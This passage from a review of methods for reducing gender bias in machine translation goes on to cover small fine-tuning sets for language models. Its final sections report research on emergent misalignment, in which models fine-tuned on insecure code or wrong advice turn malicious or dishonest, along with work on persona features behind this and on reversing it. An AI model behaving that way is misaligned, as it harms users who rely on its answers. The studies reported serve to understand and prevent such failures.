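As a shortcut, Tomalin and colleagues replaced the gendered words in the English and had their baseline model translate the result. The baseline produces grammatical German, so the words agree in gender, but it also has the bias that the new sentences are supposed to remove. If it translates "The doctor finished her shift" with the masculine *der Arzt*, the corpus gains another example of a female doctor translated as a man.

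### Retraining on a balanced corpus

Tomalin and colleagues trained the same kind of Transformer from scratch on each version of the corpus, varying the number of updates with the size of the corpus. For comparison, the last two rows show the baseline after fine-tuning on the handcrafted set. As before, M:F is the ratio of masculine to feminine translations, ΔG is the gap between men and women, and ΔS is the gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences.

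| Training | Sentence pairs | BLEU | Accuracy | M:F | ΔG | ΔS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 17.2 million | 42.7 | 60.1 | 3.4 | 18.6 | 13.4 |
| Downsampled | 15.5 million | 38.2 | 47.9 | 7.1 | 39.8 | 8.0 |
| Upsampled | 18.1 million | 40.4 | 62.0 | 3.0 | 14.6 | 17.5 |
| Counterfactual | 18.6 million | 41.1 | 59.1 | 3.4 | 19.0 | 9.0 |
| Baseline, then handcrafted set | 388 extra | 40.8 | 78.3 | 1.3 | −0.7 | 6.5 |
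| Baseline, then handcrafted set with EWC | 388 extra | 42.2 | 74.2 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 8.4 |

All three retrained models translate worse than the baseline, by 1.6 to 4.5 BLEU points. Only upsampling improved gender accuracy, by just 1.9 points. In relative terms, upsampling raised accuracy by 3.2 percent and lowered BLEU by 5.4 percent, while fine-tuning with EWC raised accuracy by 23.5 percent and lowered BLEU by 1.2 percent.

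Downsampling doubled the masculine default. Tomalin and colleagues explain that a program that checks only the English cannot detect much of the masculine German. For example, "Engineers say" contains no gendered word, so the program keeps the sentence pair, even though the German translation, *Ingenieure sagen*, is masculine. The program also deletes many of the rare sentences with feminine forms.

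The deletion rule probably caused much of the damage. It removes every sentence in which "he" or "she" appears alone, and a model could most easily learn from those sentences that "her" goes with *Ärztin*. The rule may also explain why losing a tenth of the corpus lowered BLEU by 4.5 points, since news reports are full of sentences like "he said". A less strict rule would delete only the surplus sentences about men. Upsampling cancelled the surplus with about 0.9 million extra copies, so roughly 0.9 million deletions might have been enough, instead of 1.7 million. Tomalin and colleagues chose the strict rule because it balances every batch, and they didn't test a less strict one.

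Upsampling had a different side effect, raising ΔS from 13.4 to 17.5. This makes sense if many of the repeated sentences show women in stereotypical roles, because the added training examples would then mostly use feminine forms for jobs where the model already used them.

With counterfactual augmentation, the ratio of masculine to feminine translations stayed at 3.4, about as expected if the baseline translated the reversed sentences in its usual way. Tomalin and colleagues conclude that making good counterfactual data requires a model that is already less biased.

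A corpus can also have nearly balanced gender counts and still produce a biased model. Saunders and Byrne's English–Spanish corpus, taken from the United Nations, has only 1.1 masculine sentences for every feminine one before any debiasing, but the model trained on it produced 6.3 masculine translations for every feminine one. Much of the corpus's apparent balance comes from phrases like "violence against women", which don't help a model translate sentences about female engineers.

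### Fine-tuning on large reversed sets

Saunders and Byrne tried the same kind of data for fine-tuning instead of retraining. They took all the training pairs with a gendered word in the English, which gave them 2.1 million pairs for German, 1.1 million for Spanish and 21,400 for Hebrew. From these they made four sets:

- **Original:** the pairs as they stand, with human translations.
- **Retranslated:** the same English sentences, translated by the baseline.
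- **Swapped:** the English sentences with the gender reversed, translated by the baseline.
- **Balanced:** the original and swapped sets together.

The retranslated set is a control, not a method for reducing bias. It is used to separate the effect of reversing the gender from the effect of machine translation.

| Fine-tuning set | German accuracy | German M:F | Spanish accuracy | Spanish M:F | Hebrew accuracy | Hebrew M:F |
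|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 60.1 | 3.4 | 49.6 | 6.3 | 51.3 | 2.2 |
| Original | 60.7 | 3.1 | 53.0 | 4.0 | 53.6 | 2.0 |
| Retranslated | 60.0 | 3.9 | 51.6 | 5.4 | 48.7 | 3.0 |
| Swapped | 63.0 | 3.1 | 53.7 | 4.0 | 48.1 | 2.6 |
| Balanced | 64.0 | 2.7 | 52.8 | 4.3 | 48.3 | 2.7 |

The best gain in any language was 4.1 points, compared with 14 to 19 points from the handcrafted set. Fine-tuning took several hours instead of a few minutes. The sets did little harm to general translation, since BLEU never fell by more than 0.9 points. In German, it rose to 43.4 with the swapped set.

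The control set shows that the method carries the baseline's masculine bias into the training data, and the new model learns it again. The original and retranslated sets have identical English sentences and differ only in their translations. Models fine-tuned on the baseline's translations favoured masculine forms more than those fine-tuned on the original translations in all three languages, and their accuracy was lower by 0.7 points in German, 1.4 in Spanish and 4.9 in Hebrew.

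The baseline model translated both the retranslated and swapped sets, so comparing them isolates the effect of reversing the gender. Reversal added 3.0 points in German and 2.1 in Spanish but subtracted 0.6 in Hebrew. It therefore helps a little in the two languages with better models, even with translations this poor.

The translations of the reversed sentences must often have been poor. The German baseline's scores imply that it gave only about 37 percent of the women in WinoMT a feminine form. If it did no better on the reversed sentences about female professionals, most of those translations reinforced the bias they were meant to correct. Saunders and Byrne describe the procedure as rough and recommend small-domain adaptation as more effective than counterfactual augmentation. Their results support this for counterfactual data translated by a biased model. Two million correctly reversed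 pairs might do much better, but nobody in these studies had a way to make them.

### Five versions of one multilingual model

Lee and colleagues ran the most direct comparison by another group. They fine-tuned the multilingual model SMaLL-100 on English–German data from several methods.

To build their balanced set, they searched an ordinary corpus for English sentences with gendered words of only one gender and found 415,401 masculine and 86,431 feminine ones. They discarded masculine sentences at random until the numbers matched, which left 172,862 sentences, each paired with its existing German translation. This set contains no reversed sentences. A second set, made by gender-filtered self-training (GFST), has 1.8 million machine-translated sentences that passed a check for gender errors. The third is the handcrafted set.

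The last row of the table shows their own contrastive method, which moves sentences about women and men apart in the encoder. The MT-GenEval column gives explicit accuracy.

| Fine-tuning data | Pairs | Steps | WinoMT, German | MT-GenEval, German | spBLEU, German |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | – | – | 57.4 | 54.7 | 36.0 |
| Balanced | 172,862 | 3,700 | 72.9 | 56.7 | 35.4 |
| GFST | 1,802,832 | 1,900 | 59.9 | 57.3 | 35.5 |
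| Handcrafted | 388 | 200 | 78.0 | 58.7 | 35.8 |
| Balanced, with the contrastive loss | 172,862 | 700 | 84.7 | 67.7 | 36.0 |

With ordinary fine-tuning, the handcrafted set of 388 template sentences produced larger gains than either of the large sets on both tests. On WinoMT the gain was 20.6 points, compared with 15.5 and 2.5, but on the natural sentences of MT-GenEval it was only 4.0, compared with 2.0 and 2.6. The handcrafted set's resemblance to WinoMT probably accounts for most of its lead on that test. The German test in MT-GenEval has 600 sentences, so the handcrafted set's lead over GFST is about eight sentences, which is too few to rank the two.

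The balanced set did much better here than the one made by Saunders and Byrne, which raised German accuracy by only 3.9 points. The models differ, so the two gains aren't strictly comparable, but the newer set has two clear advantages. Its German wasn't produced by the model being debiased, and each sentence contains only one gender. Lee and colleagues kept the kind of sentence that the strict downsampling rule deletes. Both procedures discard sentences to even out the counts, and which ones they discard seems to matter a great deal.

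The GFST result is weak evidence about the method. Training used 8 sentences per step and stopped after about 15,200 of the 1.8 million pairs, less than one percent. The handcrafted run went through its whole set about four times. Lee and colleagues chose the learning rate and batch size to suit their contrastive method, then used the same settings for all the other methods. They also fine-tuned on the GFST data, whereas the method's designers mainly used it to train new models from scratch.

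The contrastive method used the same 172,862 pairs as the balanced set, so the difference in results comes from the loss, not from more data. To see what had changed inside the model, Lee and colleagues took 40 job titles and compared each one's representation in "He is…" and "She is…" sentences. The average distance between the two rose from 0.19 to 0.59. Each of these sentences has only one person in it, though, so the comparison couldn't reveal a problem found later, that the method gives nearly everyone in a sentence the pronoun's gender.

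Using natural sentences doesn't prevent that error either. Across ten languages, GFST raised accuracy for the person the pronoun refers to by 1.2 points, but it raised the other person's agreement with the pronoun by 3.6 points. The contrastive method raised them by 21.1 and 24.1 points.

### Languages the fine-tuning data left out

SMaLL-100 uses the same network for all its languages, so training on German can change its Spanish. These are WinoMT accuracies for five languages that were absent from the fine-tuning data:

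| Fine-tuning data | Spanish | French | Italian | Hebrew | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 53.3 | 50.3 | 40.7 | 47.7 | 35.8 |
| Balanced | 64.7 | 59.6 | 43.4 | 49.2 | 38.8 |
| GFST | 55.9 | 54.2 | 41.4 | 47.9 | 36.3 |
| Handcrafted | 69.8 | 63.9 | 49.4 | 51.5 | 38.1 |
| Balanced, with the contrastive loss | 85.5 | 78.4 | 67.4 | 64.3 | 46.8 |

Averaged over all nine such languages, the handcrafted set gained 7.7 points, or 37 percent of its gain in German. The balanced set gained 4.7 points, or 30 percent of its gain in German. With the contrastive loss, the gain was 20.5 points, or 75 percent of the corresponding gain in German.

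This is probably because the contrastive term changes only the encoder, which processes the English text in the same way whatever the target language. Ordinary fine-tuning on German also changes how the decoder generates German, which doesn't help with Spanish. When Lee and colleagues used the contrastive method on TED talks, training on German gave an average of only 3.6 points more than training on Turkish, which has no grammatical gender.

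On MT-GenEval, hardly any improvement transferred to the seven other languages without the contrastive loss. Their average explicit accuracy was 42.3 percent before fine-tuning, 44.1 with the balanced set, 41.9 with GFST and 45.1 with the handcrafted set. With the contrastive loss, it was 56.2. These results give an engineer with one small German set and a model covering a hundred languages a reason not to expect much improvement outside German.

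### Gender-filtered self-training as designed

The strongest case for changing the full corpus comes from the designers of GFST. Choubey, Currey and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Gender Translation Accuracy with Filtered Self-Training*, work as follows:

1. Train a model on the original corpus.
2. Search English text that has no translation for sentences of one gender. A feminine sentence must have at least one feminine pronoun, no masculine pronoun and no other masculine word from the list.
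3. Translate these sentences with the model.
4. Discard every translation of a feminine sentence that contains a grammatically masculine word, and vice versa.
5. Cut the larger of the two sets to the size of the smaller, add both to the original corpus and train a new model from scratch.

The fourth step filters out the kind of error that ruined the reversed sets. For example, one sentence described a passenger who got into trouble for "using her phone" on a flight. The model translated this with *er sein Telefon* ("he" and "his phone"), so the filter removed the sentence.

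The filter also discards many correct translations, because it doesn't distinguish words for people from words for things. It rejected a correct translation of "She had her share of sorrows that money could not comfort" because *Anteil* ("share") is a masculine noun. In a small sample of feminine sentences, it kept only 6 percent. All of those had the right gender, but so did most of the ones it discarded. It kept a larger share of the whole German set, 428,000 of 1.8 million. These losses are acceptable because English text without translations is plentiful and the same sentences can be used for every target language.

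The new sentences don't balance the corpus completely. In the original German data, masculine-only sentences outnumbered feminine-only ones by about 7 to 1. Adding 428,000 of each reduces the ratio to roughly 1.5 to 1.

| | German | French | Hebrew | Italian | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original sentence pairs | 5.2 million | 35.7 million | 180,000 | 161,000 | 1.6 million |
| Feminine pairs added | 428,000 | 150,000 | 29,000 | 81,000 | 184,000 |
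| Accuracy, baseline | 75.5 | 66.2 | 47.5 | 38.8 | 34.1 |
| Accuracy, retrained | 85.4 | 71.0 | 48.6 | 50.0 | 39.0 |
| Accuracy, fine-tuned | 83.2 | 72.2 | 47.2 | 40.9 | 36.1 |
| BLEU, baseline | 41.7 | 40.5 | 23.4 | 34.5 | 25.7 |
| BLEU, retrained | 41.8 | 40.2 | 23.8 | 34.6 | 26.6 |
| BLEU, fine-tuned | 41.8 | 41.1 | 23.6 | 34.3 | 24.6 |

Retraining raised accuracy in all five languages and left BLEU about the same or slightly better. Changing the full corpus therefore doesn't have to damage general quality, although it did in all three earlier experiments. The filter accounts for the gain in accuracy. When Choubey and colleagues added the same number of random machine-translated sentences instead, average accuracy rose only from 52.4 to 52.7, compared with 58.8 for GFST. Adding only the feminine sentences brought German accuracy to 84.0 percent, while adding only the masculine ones left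 it at 75.5.

It is hard to say whether GFST beats the handcrafted set, because GFST's German baseline already scored 75.5 percent, while the one used by Saunders and Byrne scored 60.1. Getting everyone but the neutral people right would score 93.8, so one rough way to compare the methods is by how much of the gap between the baseline and that score each one closed. GFST closed 54 percent of the gap without losing BLEU. The handcrafted set with early stopping also closed 54 percent but lost 1.9 points of BLEU, and lattice rescoring with the converged model closed 64 percent and lost 0.2. The two approaches are therefore about equally good in German.

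In Hebrew, the handcrafted set helped much more than GFST. Both groups had about 180,000 training pairs and baselines near 50 percent, but GFST added 1.1 points and the handcrafted set added 14.4. Self-training can only use translations that the first model gets right, and the Hebrew model produced just 29,000 acceptable feminine sentences from 1.8 million attempts. The handcrafted set doesn't have this limit because a person wrote its 388 sentences.

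Choubey and colleagues also fine-tuned their baselines on the new sentences, mixed with an equal number from the original corpus. This took less compute than retraining and worked nearly as well in German and slightly better in French, but the gain in Italian fell from 11.2 points to 2.1. They call the fine-tuned models consistently more accurate than the baselines, though the Hebrew one scored 0.3 points lower. The German gain of 7.7 points is three times GFST's gain in the multilingual comparison, so fine-tuning instead of retraining can't be the main reason for the poor result there. The very short training run and the different model are more likely reasons.

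Fluent speakers checked 100 of the WinoMT translations for each of three languages. They judged that accuracy rose from 79 to 93 percent in German and from 50 to 65 percent in Italian, but went from 80 to 79 percent in Russian. The automatic score for the same Russian baseline was 34.1, far below the speakers' 80. The speakers counted a translation as correct if it suited either gender, as when "the guard" became the Italian *la guardia*, a feminine noun that can refer to a man. Such cases made up at most 11 percent of any set, far too few to explain the gap. Automatic WinoMT scores for Russian, including those in the other comparisons, deserve little trust.

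MuST-SHE, the test taken from TED talks, also provides some evidence from natural speech. Retraining raised Italian accuracy from 32.5 to 41.9 percent for women and from 58.8 to 61.6 percent for men. In French, accuracy rose 3.4 points for women and fell 1.2 points for men.

One variant starts with German text written by people, filters it by gender and machine-translates it into English. The model therefore learns to produce human-written German, and mistakes in the English matter less. This brought German accuracy to 87.7 percent, higher than any other German model in the paper. This is consistent with the earlier finding that training on human translations produced less masculine models than training on the baseline model's own translations. But the method needed 90 million German sentences to yield as much usable data as 26 million English ones had.

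### Supplying the gender with the input

Another retraining method adds gender information to the English text without changing the balance of the corpus. Stafanovičs, Bergmanis and Pinnis (2020) propose it in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Machine Translation with Target Gender Annotations*, reasoning that a model relies on stereotypes when it lacks this information.

A program analyses each target sentence, finds the grammatical gender of every word, and attaches it as a label to the matching English word. The labels are F for feminine, M for masculine, N for neuter and U for unknown. Words for objects are labelled too, which can help the model choose between translations. In Latvian, for example, "injury" corresponds to *trauma* when labelled F and to *ievainojums* when labelled M. Because the labels help the model predict the translation, it learns to rely on them. The researchers train on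 two copies of the corpus, one with these labels and one with every label set to U, so that the model can also translate without them.

The target sentence isn't available when the model is in use, so a coreference tool, which identifies whom a pronoun refers to, labels the person F or M from the English sentence. The table shows WinoMT accuracy with labels from the better of two such tools and with labels from the answer key.

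| | German | French | Latvian | Lithuanian | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 66.7 | 48.6 | 27.9 | 38.0 | 32.3 |
| Labels from the tool | 81.5 | 74.4 | 39.3 | 47.2 | 51.4 |
| Correct labels | 89.0 | 81.5 | 42.7 | 52.8 | 55.9 |
| BLEU on news, baseline | 45.4 | 36.6 | 16.6 | 14.8 | 27.1 |
| BLEU on news, all labels unknown | 45.3 | 36.4 | 17.0 | 14.7 | 26.7 |

The 25.8-point gain in French was the largest from any of the retraining methods. General translation quality hardly changed, and only the drop in BLEU for Russian was statistically significant.

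In German, ΔS was 14.4 for the baseline, 1.7 with correct labels and 11.1 with the coreference tool's labels. The translation model has largely stopped inferring gender from the profession, but the tool apparently still does, and the model follows the tool's labels.

The small tagged sets in the previous section use the same idea with far less training. With automatic tags, the V3 and V4 sets raised German accuracy from 60.1 percent to about 80, close to the retrained model's 81.5. With correct labels, the retrained model was clearly better, at 89.0 percent compared with 80.6 for V4. This advantage would matter most where the gender is known from outside the sentence, for example because users of a chat service have stated it. Stafanovičs and colleagues don't report which gender their model gives the second person in each sentence, the issue V3 was mainly designed to address.

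### Adding a little of the corpus to the small set

Naik and colleagues reversed sentences from corpora of 35 to 135 million pairs, but fine-tuned on fewer than 2,000 pairs in every experiment. Their results therefore support using small sets drawn from the corpus. They do not show whether counterfactual augmentation could work at full scale if the reversed sentences were good enough.

They did find a way to combine the handcrafted set with a small amount of ordinary data, by adding 200 random training pairs for Spanish and 500 each for French and Italian. In French, the handcrafted set alone had lowered BLEU by about one point on average, and adding the random pairs reduced that loss to 0.4.

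| Fine-tuning data | Spanish accuracy | French accuracy | Italian accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 55.8 | 53.5 | 41.2 |
| Handcrafted | 76.8 | 78.2 | 56.8 |
| Handcrafted and random | 75.9 | 72.2 | 55.8 |
| Handcrafted, random and reversed natural pairs | 78.8 | 75.1 | 60.2 |

Naik and colleagues recommend this as a simpler replacement for EWC and lattice rescoring. It seems to be one in Spanish and Italian, where the random pairs lowered accuracy by about a point. In French they lowered it by six points, so an engineer would still have to check both scores. Adding the reversed natural pairs gave the best accuracy in Spanish and Italian, which suggests that the model learns partly different things from templates and natural sentences.

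### Should developers remove bias before training?

The European Union's 2019 guidelines say that biases in a dataset need "to be addressed prior to training", and British government guidance from the same year tells developers to use only fair datasets. The EU guidelines were voluntary and predate the EU's AI Act, so the dispute is about principle, not current law.

Tomalin and colleagues think the principle is wrong as a general rule. They argue that nobody can remove the bias from translation data by hand, that automatic methods are crude, and that the resulting models translate worse and are often no fairer. They accept that debiasing may be possible for other kinds of data. They object that high-level guidance treats all AI systems as if they were alike, and they attribute this to a divide between the people who build such systems and the people who discuss them.

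They also point out that a rule against biased data assumes someone can find the bias. Counting pronouns is easy, but it is much harder to notice that "girl" mostly appears in sexualised contexts. Researchers' choice of what to count determines the remedy and how they measure its success. Fine-tuning avoids part of this problem, because the engineer only has to describe the desired behaviour. Saunders and Byrne add that fine-tuning protects privacy, since the engineer doesn't need to see the original data.

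Tomalin and colleagues draw a broader conclusion than their experiments support. They tested three simple procedures on one language pair, and their downsampling rule was about as destructive as such a rule can be. A month after their article appeared, Choubey and colleagues showed that adding carefully filtered sentences before training can improve the translation of gender without harming anything else. Yet their method, GFST, would hardly satisfy the guidelines either, because it needs a first model trained on the biased corpus and leaves the final corpus unbalanced.

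Tomalin and colleagues also raise the possibility of a law requiring systems to score well enough on measures of bias while still performing well in general. Developers could then use whichever method worked. Choosing the test would be difficult, because a model can do very well on WinoMT by giving everyone in the sentence the same gender.

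## Small curated sets in large language models

A translation model has one task, and the handcrafted gender set changes one aspect of how the model does it. A general language model also answers questions, writes code and gives advice, so a small set can affect much more of its behaviour, intentionally or not. In pretraining, such a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. In post-training, developers fine-tune it to act as a helpful assistant, often on millions of examples. Several experiments have tested how much a few dozen to a few thousand examples can change a model's behaviour.

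### Eighty answers for GPT-3

*Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* (Solaiman and Dennison, 2021) describes an early attempt at OpenAI to change what GPT-3 wrote about sensitive topics. Solaiman and Dennison chose eight categories, including health, injustice and terrorism, and wrote down a position on each. Their position on human characteristics, for example, was that the model should treat beauty as subjective.

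The researchers then wrote 80 questions, and a professional writer answered them in 40 to 340 words each. Seventy questions covered broad subjects such as history and science, and only ten addressed topics on which GPT-3 had done badly, such as "What makes a person beautiful?" They fine-tuned the model on the set twice in batches of four, for a total of 40 updates, fewer than the 64 that Saunders and colleagues used for gender. To find out whether good prose alone would have the same effect, they also trained control models on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia.

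Human evaluators rated how well each answer matched the intended position, without knowing which model had written it. Models trained on the 80 answers scored higher than both the originals and the controls, and the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, improved most. Of the 40 test questions, 34 had no similar question in the training set, so the effect had spread to new topics as intended. The largest model lost little general ability, staying within 1 percent of its original score on 12 of 18 tests, including arithmetic and analogies, and within 3 percent on the other six.

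Fine-tuning changed some associations in unplanned ways. In sentence completions about women, the words most typical of the original models included references to motherhood and anatomy. After fine-tuning, they included "independent" but also "tomboy". For Muslims, the top word in the largest model changed from "brotherhood", a reference to Islamism, to "heterosexual".

The test questions for the human ratings were all in American English and had the same question-and-answer format as the training set, so the ratings don't show whether the change extends to other kinds of text. *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (2022) objects that the method takes a lot of human labour and depends on the values of the engineers, writers and evaluators. Solaiman and Dennison concede that their positions reflect a US perspective.

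### A thousand examples for an assistant

Two years later, Zhou, Liu and colleagues tested in *LIMA* (2023) whether 1,000 examples could replace all of post-training. They started from a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model that had only been pretrained. They took 750 questions and answers from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, wrote 200 more themselves and added 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. The prompts varied widely, but the answers all had the tone of a helpful assistant.

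Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other systems. They rated LIMA's answer as equal or better in 43 percent of comparisons with GPT-4, 46 percent with Claude, 58 percent with Google's Bard and 65 percent with OpenAI's DaVinci003. LIMA also did better than a version of the same LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 automatically generated examples.

Those products are long out of date, but Zhou and colleagues' explanation is still influential. Their "Superficial Alignment Hypothesis" is that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and post-training only teaches it which style and format to use with people. The handcrafted gender set probably worked for a similar reason.

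A second experiment supports the hypothesis. The 1,000 training examples included no multi-turn conversations, and LIMA failed in 15 of 42 turns when the researchers chatted with it. They then added 30 conversations and trained a new version, which failed in only 1 of 46 turns. The share of excellent replies rose from 45 to 76 percent.

Refusing harmful requests worked less well. The set contained 13 examples of refusals. LIMA responded safely to 80 percent of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It was more likely to give an unsafe answer when the user only implied the malicious intent.

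The test may also have favoured LIMA somewhat. A second group of the paper's authors wrote most of the test prompts, and they had been in contact with the group that wrote training prompts. In a sample of 50 test prompts, 43 had a training example with a related format. On 20 prompts without such an example, LIMA gave excellent answers 45 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent in the original sample, but it failed more often.

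### What a few examples don't add

*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) objects that this broad claim rests on a limited set of chatbot-style experiments. People who compare two chat answers may mostly notice style, so the paper instead tests how models improve on specific tasks as the fine-tuning data grow. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) summarises this line of work as showing that format and style stop improving after as few as 100 examples, while reasoning keeps improving with more data.

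The same division appears in translation. In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Translate*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the pretrained model Llama-2 7B on 32 sentence pairs, three or four for each of ten translation directions. On average over 11 directions, the fine-tuned model translated as well as or better than three general-purpose assistants of similar size, including the official chat version of Llama-2. Increasing the training set from 32 pairs to 1,024 raised the COMET score by about 2 points, and increasing it further to 75,000 added only another 0.5.

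Zhu and colleagues conclude that the examples in a small fine-tuning set mainly show the model which task to perform. They tested this by fine-tuning Llama-2 on 1,024 pairs for Icelandic and for Hausa, two languages that hardly occur in its pretraining data. The model produced words in these languages, but its translations often meant something very different from the original. Such small sets bring out an existing ability but don't add a new language. This fits the poor results Wróblewska and Żuk got when they tried to teach a model inclusive Polish.

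A model can also learn the wrong task. When all the training examples were translations into English, Llama-2 became much worse at translating out of English, perhaps because it had learned to always answer in English. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the German translations in the training data with word-for-word ones. The model then translated literally in other directions too. It translated *Das finde ich ehrlich gesagt sehr ärgerlich* as "The find I honestly said very annoying", whereas a model trained on clean data wrote "I find that really annoying."

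Zhu and colleagues found that as few as 32 flawed examples could noticeably lower translation quality. Word-for-word translations into Hausa did less damage. The researchers suggest that Llama-2 knew too little Hausa to recognise and imitate the flaw. If so, flaws in a small dataset matter most in languages the model already handles well.

None of this shows that a few examples would correct gender errors. Instruction tuning made TowerInstruct much more accurate at translating references to women, but Manna and colleagues say it is unclear which part of that training was responsible.

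### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on programming requests answered with code that contained security flaws. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, which they called emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not appear when they trained on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational material.

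The published rates depend on the questions asked. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was about 20 percent on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected because they showed interesting behaviour, but 6 percent on 48 questions fixed in advance.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found the effect outside code too. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 questions and answers in areas such as health, law and car maintenance. Incorrect answers caused broad misalignment in every area, while correct answers to the same questions did not. Subtly wrong answers, which reviewers are more likely to miss, had slightly more effect than obviously wrong ones.

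The researchers looked for a cause by splitting GPT-4o's internal activity into many recurring patterns, called features, and comparing these before and after fine-tuning. One feature that became more active is normally active on text by morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original model's activity produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activity suppressed such answers.

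Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learned many kinds of character in pretraining, and that fine-tuning on wrong answers can lower the loss by making a bad character more likely. That character also behaves badly elsewhere. On this account, too, fine-tuning shifts probabilities between things the model could already produce. Here, though, it makes a whole pattern of behaviour more likely, not just a word as with *Arzt* and *Ärztin*.

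The effect has been replicated, but not in every model. Schreiber and Goldstein tested 12 open models with between 4 and 671 billion parameters. They counted a model as affected only if training on insecure code made it significantly worse than training on secure code. Two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, were affected in both of two training runs, and three were affected in one run. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports a drop in alignment in all four models it tested: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two Qwen models with 235 and 397 billion parameters. Larger models therefore seem more susceptible, just as they responded more strongly to the 80 answers in PALMS.

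### Stopping early and reversing the damage

Early stopping can work here as it does in translation. Schreiber and Goldstein saved a copy of each model every few updates and looked for the last copy that showed no significant misalignment. The table covers every run in which the effect appeared. Each run had about 40 updates of 128 examples each.

| Model | Last safe update | Share of the coding task learned by then |
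|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first run | 8 | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, second run | 8 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 36 | 99% |
| Qwen3-235B, first run | 24 | 97% |
| Qwen3-235B, second run | 12 | 75% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 32 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 28 | 87% |

In five of the seven runs, the model had learned at least 90 percent of the task before the wider misalignment appeared. Many companies that offer fine-tuning as a service don't give customers copies of the model saved partway through training, so the researchers tried a much lower learning rate with GPT-4o. This removed 76.5 percent of the misalignment and kept 97.7 percent of the task performance.

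Misalignment was harder to prevent when models were trained on reckless medical advice. All 12 models became misaligned, on average when they had learned only 39 percent of the task, and in no case could early stopping prevent this and still let the model learn 90 percent of the task. Medical advice is much closer than code to test questions about harm and safety, which may be why the models couldn't learn the task without becoming misaligned.

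Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, had a similar result with risky financial advice. In most of their experiments, misalignment grew as the training loss fell. Changing how the learning rate rose and fell during training didn't clearly reduce misalignment among models that had learned the data equally well.

The damage is often easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, then trained the resulting model on secure code for 35 updates of four examples each (140 examples in total, although the paper gives 120). Misalignment fell to 0.1 percent, which was a single ambiguous answer. Training on correct health advice instead lowered it to 0.5 percent.

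On a broader set of tests, some unwanted behaviours were still above their original level after 180 updates. The model trained on health advice also remained more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. Unrelated good examples may therefore suppress the spread of unwanted behaviour without fully removing the narrow habit that caused it. Wang and colleagues caution that light fine-tuning may not fix other kinds of misalignment.

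### Size, diversity and quality

Zhou and colleagues found that training a smaller LLaMA model on 16 times as many examples from the same source did not improve the results. Varied questions from Stack Exchange worked better than the same number of how-to questions, and filtering the answers for quality raised the score by half a point on a six-point scale.

More recent work also suggests that size matters less than content. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI systems developed 1,601 methods for correcting problems such as hallucination and social bias. Among methods whose training set size could be estimated, those that used more data for a given problem did not score better. Methods for hallucination used about ten times as many examples as methods for social bias. The methods also differed in many other ways, so comparing their scores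 does not isolate the effect of size.

The examples in a small training set need to be diverse in meaning. *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (2026) describes an experiment that replaced some of the prompts in a training set with alternative tokenizations of the remaining prompts. For training on the model's outputs, these extra versions were no substitute for prompts with new meanings. The handcrafted gender set has very little diversity of meaning, which may be one reason it helps much less on natural text than on WinoMT.

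Two sets of equal size on the same subject can also have very different effects. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that training on one selection of 5 percent of a harmful dataset produced a misalignment rate of up to 60 percent, while another selection of the same size produced a rate of only 20 percent. Removing a fifth of the harmful examples could even increase misalignment, depending on which ones were removed. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that changing only the format of the prompts in several datasets altered how strongly the models became misaligned.

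Wang and colleagues found that, with sets of 6,000 examples, mild misalignment appeared once 25 percent of the health answers or 75 percent of the code answers were wrong. With 5 percent errors, the model still passed the misalignment test, but the feature linked to bad characters was already more active, so passing the test doesn't show that such a set is safe.

Fine-tuning on correct answers can also cause harm. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on human-written answers to chemistry questions. Both the highest-rated and the lowest-rated answers caused some broad misalignment, though the lowest-rated ones caused more. The researchers suggest that emergent misalignment may partly be catastrophic forgetting of the safe behaviour that the model learned in post-training.

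Reading a small dataset is not a reliable way to predict its side effects. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used an automated search to find 6,575 sets, most with about 150 examples, that look like ordinary training data but cause unrelated unwanted behaviour. Machine learning researchers correctly identified a set's side effect 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A leading language model was right 86 percent of the time. Because the search deliberately looked for such sets, it doesn't show how common they are. But Ye and colleagues cite an unplanned case in which data about business skills made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest.

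A carefully made set can still work well. For *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (Sencar, Beka and colleagues, 2026), seven scholars spent about a year collecting roughly 2,800 questions and answers in Arabic and English, based on Islamic ethical and legal traditions. They kept only questions that at least one of three existing models had answered unacceptably. The questions covered medicine, economics and politics as well as religion, and the answers had to acknowledge legitimate disagreement between scholars.

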